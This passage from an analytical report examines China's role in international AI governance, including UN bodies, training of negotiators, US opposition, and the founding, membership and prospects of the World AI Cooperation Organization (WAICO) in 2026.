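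1. In the short term, China should vigorously take part in international AI forums wherever and however it can.
2. In the medium term, it should support the creation of a global AI governance body within the UN.
3. In the long term, it should help shape an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Schaefer's summary does not name the official. The texts of Two Sessions proposals are not public, as Yu explains in *Two Sessions on AI*, so readers cannot check how the official argued the case or whether the proposal included a staffing plan.

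The timing is easier to explain. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that people in China had thought they might be level with the United States in AI until ChatGPT "shattered that perception". Once they saw they were behind in the technology, being outside the talks worried them more.

The proposal carried little formal weight, since delegates to the Two Sessions can suggest policies but have little real power. AI Safety in China reported that on 7 March, during the same meetings, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for an international AI governance institution under the UN. The proposal therefore fit official thinking, and may have repeated government policy more than changed it.

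China has since made the most progress on the first stage. It signed the Paris summit statement and now has CnAISDA to represent it abroad. The UN has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, but neither has regulatory power. The third stage remains distant, especially because Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI.

### Chinese nationals in international posts

Around 2020, Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, covering food, civil aviation, industry and telecommunications. By early 2023, only the food agency still had a Chinese head. Chinese nationals have also served as presidents of ISO and the IEC in the past decade. China is less well represented in lower-ranking posts. The UN has repeatedly listed China among the countries with too few nationals in its Secretariat, although China now pays about a fifth of the regular budget.

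The secretary-general of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, can choose subjects and bring people together, but member states decide on the standards that affect regulation. Zhao Houlin held the post from 2015 to 2022. In the first issue of *ITU News* for 2018, he announced the second AI for Good summit, which the ITU organised with more than 25 other UN bodies. His editorial promoted trustworthy and inclusive AI without mentioning any Chinese proposal. Cheng and Zeng wrote their pessimistic assessment while he was still in office.

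Counting nationals is also a poor measure of influence because the UN's staff and the experts on its AI bodies are supposed to be independent. The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, served in a personal capacity, as do the 40 members of the new scientific panel. No more than two of the 40 may have the same nationality, so China can't gain a larger voice on the panel by nominating more people, and it matters much more whether the Chinese members write well and persuade their colleagues.

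Smaller posts can be more useful than prominent ones. For example, the Chinese convenors in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI standards, are supposed to be neutral, as are holders of more prominent posts, but they learn early what other countries will accept.

### Training, secondments and publishing in English

Chinese proposals on training mostly concern engineers. At the 2024 Two Sessions, Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, proposed AI lessons during compulsory schooling and more AI degrees at universities. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi'anxin, asked for more specialists in AI and security. A delegate from the state broadcaster wanted people who understood both AI and traditional culture, but none of these proposals would train people to negotiate treaties.

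Lu and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem. In their Chinese text, they want China to present its values and experience "in a way the international community can understand and accept", but they offer no plan for training or staffing. Instead, they would make companies a main force in rule-making because they think large technology firms know the risks best. Companies could supply technical knowledge quickly, but they would also defend their own products, and foreign governments might doubt their independence from the Chinese state.

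Joint training in law, technology and diplomacy would address the drafting problem more directly. A negotiator who understands model testing can tell whether a proposed duty is practical, and one with legal training can spot a vague definition before it causes a dispute. China has some foundations for this training. In 2021 Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University started a project on AI and the international rule of law. The China Scholarship Council, a government body, funds student internships at international organisations.

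Secondments, in which an organisation lends staff to another for a year or two, would teach skills that are hard to learn in a classroom. A Chinese engineer working for a standards body would see why committees reject proposals and get to know the people who comment on them. The main difficulty is finding willing hosts. Bodies that China already belongs to could accept seconded staff fairly easily, but foreign safety institutes would have strong reasons to refuse because they handle unreleased models.

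Think tanks can stay in contact when governments are not talking. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, founded in 2018 under the former diplomat Fu Ying, runs a project on AI and international security and an exchange programme for young researchers. One of its stated aims is to explain Chinese policy abroad. This is reasonable for a think tank, but foreign participants will learn more when its researchers also criticise that policy, as Xiao did over Beijing's failure to publish a clear agenda for talks.

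Xiao's article is also a good argument for publishing in English. It proposed emergency contact points for AI shortly before the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for incidents. There is no evidence that officials took the idea from Xiao, but American readers could at least examine a specific Chinese proposal. Many articles for foreign readers are less useful because they mainly restate official positions. Chen (2026), for example, presents China's "vision and actions" in *AI for good, co-creating the future*, published in English by the state broadcaster CGTN just before the World AI Conference. Chen Zhimin heads Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, whose researchers' more detailed work on how restrictions affect cooperation would probably interest foreign specialists more.

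### Distrust or lack of skill

Training would achieve little if other governments reject Chinese proposals because they come from China. Cheng and Zeng consider this a bigger obstacle than poor drafting. They argue that China's emphasis on sovereignty and the state clashes with the liberal values behind many AI initiatives, and that geopolitical rivalry makes the clash worse.

The 2020 election for head of the World Intellectual Property Organization supports them. China's candidate, Wang Binying, was a deputy head who had worked there for almost three decades. The United States campaigned against her, and she lost to Daren Tang of Singapore by 55 votes to 28. Wang clearly didn't lose for lack of experience, but Tang was also well qualified, so the vote does not prove that distrust decided the result.

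Greater skill among Chinese experts can also increase distrust. Cheng and Zeng write that the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI partly to counter China's growing influence, including on facial recognition standards at the UN. In that case, the Chinese experts' success worried the United States, and better drafting would have increased that concern.

Distrust of China has not stopped all its progress in international bodies. Chinese experts gained posts and published standards in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, while relations with the United States were getting worse. The subcommittee's voting rules help because no single country can veto a Chinese proposal. Training experts is most likely to increase China's influence in bodies like this, where it already has a vote and other members can judge a text on its technical merits.

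Many developing countries don't share Washington's suspicions. Wong writes in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China is gaining diplomatic ground there with its message of development and inclusion, and that cheap open Chinese models could help entrench Chinese standards. Officials there will still need technical advice and clear documents in languages they use, and China will need trained people to provide them.

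## Working through the United Nations and founding new organisations

Trained negotiators can achieve most in forums where their country already has a vote or helped write the founding text. China is pursuing two large remedies on this basis. It wants the United Nations, where it is an insider, to have a stronger role in AI, and it is founding new organisations. These remedies can conflict, because every new organisation competes with the UN for governments' attention and money.

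### What "main channel" means

Jiang and Jiang, the Fudan researchers who praised the UN cybercrime convention as "hard law", define the "main channel" as a role in which the UN would connect separate institutions, bring their norms into line and protect the common interest, with the active cooperation of everyone else. The UN would not have sole authority over AI. Its role would fall between that of a regulator with strong powers and that of a coordinator with purely technical tasks.

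Under this definition, the G7 and the OECD could keep writing principles as long as those principles were compatible with the UN's. This position is milder than Chinese complaints about small-group forums suggest.

Jiang and Jiang cite a UN report from July 2025 that listed 729 AI projects at 53 UN bodies, 79 per cent more projects than a year earlier. UN texts also influence governments that have no duty to follow them. Tanzania's AI strategy and the ethics guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) both draw on UNESCO's Recommendation, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited it in a ruling on the use of generative AI in the courts. Jiang and Jiang also count nearly 100 countries for UNESCO's assessment of AI readiness, but some of them have not started it.

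The two researchers also concede that the UN has not yet produced an AI norm that differs clearly from what others propose. This is a problem for their argument, because China gains little if the UN, its main channel, mostly adopts principles that the OECD or the EU wrote first. The closest thing to an exception is China's 2024 resolution, which they call the first consensus document devoted to AI capacity building.

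### Weaknesses inside the UN

Responsibility for AI is scattered across the UN. The UN has had an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies since early 2025, but Jiang and Jiang say it still lacks a specialised department that could bring together AI work inside and outside the UN system. Mandates overlap, and offices struggle to share resources and may start competing with each other.

Most of the UN's tools for AI are also voluntary, so it is unclear how far governments follow them. Some binding treaties could already apply. The Biological Weapons Convention might cover the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and the convention against racial discrimination might cover biased algorithms. The UN has not settled how these treaties would apply to AI, but doing so could be faster than negotiating a new one, because most governments have already accepted both.

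Members also tend to avoid sensitive subjects so that they can reach consensus. The UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI both leave out military uses. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, but talks on autonomous weapons that began in 2014 have produced nothing binding. Yao and colleagues blame the consensus rule, which lets a few states stop the talks. Neither Fudan text examines China's record on military AI. China did not back the 2024 blueprint on the subject or the 2026 declaration in Spain, so it might not welcome a UN forum that took it up.

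Jiang and Jiang are much better at describing these weaknesses than at proposing remedies. In part of one sentence in their conclusion, they say China should help the UN improve its internal mechanisms, adapt its measures to different circumstances and coordinate the many parties involved. They do not propose a lead office, a budget or a treaty to start with.

### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the call for a framework

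General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 established the UN's newest AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Participants discussed the panel's early work at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. Yao and colleagues expect a more detailed report and a meeting in New York in 2027.

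Supporters of the resolution had different hopes for it. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the "Group of 77 and China", emphasised sovereignty, fair access and full participation in shaping AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasised shared knowledge and experience. The two groups could agree on the new bodies without settling their differences because neither body can make binding rules.

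On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is very little time, given that the cybercrime convention took five years from the Russian resolution to adoption. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work.

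His call fits China's long-standing support for a UN institution on AI. But independent oversight could test that support, because inspectors might want the kind of access to models that Chatham House believes China cannot grant.

### American opposition

The United States is the most powerful opponent of a central UN role. According to Jiang and Jiang, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control and govern AI centrally. The US government would rather have other countries build on American technology. At the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the United States wanted the world to use the "American AI stack", from chips upwards.

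Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a wider US retreat. The Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left both the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber skills. Basu argues that this gives China an opportunity.

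The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it cannot block a framework that most countries support. But a framework without the United States would lack authority over many of the companies that build the most capable models. It could still help countries that buy AI agree on what to demand from their suppliers.

Jiang and Jiang see America's AI Action Plan as a defence of hegemony and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan as an offer to share. The comparison is unfair, because the American document is mostly a national industrial strategy and the Chinese one is written for diplomacy. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with China's domestic "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy.

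They also warn that forums outside the UN divert attention from it, especially forums that started earlier, work faster and have members with similar interests. They apply this argument to the EU, the OECD and the G7. It also applies to WAICO, which their article does not mention, although China had proposed it ten months before the article was published.

### WAICO's founding agreement

Governments signed the agreement on WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

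*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecoms body of post-Soviet states, gives a more practical list of WAICO's aims and functions. The organisation is meant to widen access to AI technology and services and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy products. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software.

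Neither summary covers WAICO's organs, voting rules or funding, or the number of ratifications it needs. These details will largely determine how much power China has:

- If each member has one vote and a majority decides, smaller countries can outvote China.
- If members decide by consensus, any of them can block a proposal, as in the UN's weapons talks.
- If votes depend on contributions, China will probably have the most. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, China has about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block major decisions that need a three-quarters majority.

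Under any voting rule, WAICO's staff may hesitate to publish a bad test result for a Chinese model if China pays most of the organisation's budget.

### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries were founding signatories. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 12 from Asia and 10 from Africa. The others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. The United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the EU did not sign as founders. The foreign ministry and RCC do not name India, Japan or South Korea among the Asian founders, though neither gives a full list.

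Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Chinese officials now count 38 founding members, one more than the original 29 plus these eight, possibly because some reports leave China out of the 29.

WAICO's membership overlaps heavily with that of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping of ten countries in Europe and Asia. Nine of the ten are parties to the group's 2025 statement on AI, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, and all nine have since signed the WAICO agreement. The statement does not include India, the tenth member.

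China was the first country to ratify the agreement creating WAICO, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. The legislature approved it in November in a one-sentence decision without reservations. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. Since July, WAICO has mainly gained more signatures and one ratification, and it has no record of work to judge.

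### Training, regional centres and open models

China is already offering developing countries practical help without waiting for WAICO. In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, Xi made three pledges for the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026):

- 5,000 places on AI training courses
- AI application centres with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
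- an AI weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries

Five thousand training places amount to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight per country if shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77. That could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it is too few to train a national workforce.

The regional centres extend an existing network. A centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and China has another with Laos. Jiang and Jiang also mention three UN-linked training seminars since September 2024, a laboratory with Pakistan for AI in farming, and agreements on digital infrastructure between Chinese companies and partners in the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Brazil.

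Yao and colleagues argue that such help should go beyond equipment sales, access to platforms and short courses. They say developing countries need local computing power, specialists, models that work in their own languages, and tools for testing safety, or they will become dependent on a new supplier. By this standard, China's training places are the weakest of its pledges, and the regional centres could be the most useful, depending on who controls their computers and data.

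Open models are probably China's most effective form of AI diplomacy, because other countries can use them without joining anything. Yao and colleagues report that in Malaysia, Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national AI laboratory is adapting models from Z.ai. Both projects are part of Malaysia's effort to build AI under its own control. A country that stores a model on its own computers keeps it even if relations with China worsen.

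The largest open models are still expensive to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists among that month's news, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require ten of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips just to hold them in memory. Many poorer countries would have to rent this capacity or use a smaller model.

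Systems built on open models also inherit problems from the models' makers, as the Ugandan chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen-3 did. China's offer will become less attractive if the authorities limit foreign access to the country's best models, as they were reportedly considering in July.

### What WAICO could change

WAICO could help with some of the barriers to China's participation much more than with others.

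| Barrier | What WAICO could add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from forums | A permanent forum that China helped found | China would still be outside the G7, the OECD and the network of safety institutes |
| Exchange of risk information | A way to warn countries that use Chinese models | China's reporting rules would still miss many dangerous test results |
| Policing | More contact with countries such as Laos and Vietnam | Police would still need legal assistance to get evidence |
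| Standards | Joint positions before votes in other bodies | ISO, the IEC and the ITU would still issue the main standards |
| Divided responsibilities at home | Little | China would still lack an AI law and a single counterpart for foreigners |
| Expertise | Posts in which Chinese staff draft texts with foreign colleagues | Other governments might still distrust Chinese proposals |

Standards are the most promising area after representation, because harmonising them is one of WAICO's main functions. Its members could agree on a position before voting at ISO, where a few dozen countries might well block a draft they opposed. Passing a draft of their own would be harder, since many WAICO countries may not take part in the AI committee's work.

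Risk information is a bigger gap, because neither list of WAICO's aims and functions mentions incident reporting. If a Chinese developer found a serious flaw in an open model, WAICO could still pass the warning to governments whose hospitals or banks use the model. It would be much less useful for warnings between leading developers, because the United States is not a member. The channel that Beijing and Washington agreed on in September is better suited to those warnings.

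WAICO helps least with policing. In the Hangzhou voice-cloning case, the American AI company and the European server would both be in non-member countries. A WAICO agreement with Laos or Vietnam on AI standards would not give Chinese police the right to raid a scam centre there.

### Filling a gap or splitting governance

The Chinese government presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide" (CGTN, 2026). The state newspaper *Economic Daily* adds that technology is advancing rapidly, governance is fragmented, and developing countries are badly under-represented.

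The membership gives this argument some support. In the UN advisory body's count, only six of Africa's 54 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives. At least 13 African countries have signed the WAICO agreement, so it has brought in at least seven that had joined none of them. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. But WAICO's 38 members are only about a fifth of the UN's membership, and most of the Global South has not signed.

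Critics fear that China will use WAICO to spread its own approach to AI. Basu expects Beijing to build agreement among the members first and then use that agreement to coordinate their positions at the UN. This is plausible, and other groups of countries do the same. However, China can already coordinate positions through the Group of Friends on AI capacity building, a group of about 80 members that it leads with Zambia. It also won broad support for its 2024 resolution without WAICO. A permanent organisation would mainly make such coordination more regular.

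*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published in Australia's *The Strategist*, warns that China is exporting norms that ignore human and political rights. It also doubts that China will succeed, because few countries supported the space weapons treaty that China and Russia proposed in 2008. That comparison is weak because the treaty would have restricted what countries could do, while WAICO offers them training and technology, which makes it much easier to join.

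WAICO could also split AI governance further. The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement, which China supported, opposes fragmentation and duplication, and China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". China responds that WAICO follows the UN Charter and is open to more members. That openness makes it less exclusive than the G7. But Stan notes that no country had formally announced membership before the signing ceremony, so it is hard to tell how much the other founders contributed to the text. Countries that join now will have to accept an agreement they did not write, which is what Chinese analysts dislike about the G7's texts.

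Jiang and Jiang write that the international community generally views China's role in AI governance positively, and they cite the attention that foreign media and the Carnegie Endowment gave to a Chinese cooperation initiative. Such attention can be critical, however. In a May 2026 essay for Carnegie, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. The signatures in July made that judgment out of date, but another of Basu's observations still holds: many of these governments use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars while also valuing human rights safeguards and links with the United States and the EU. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the WAICO agreement.
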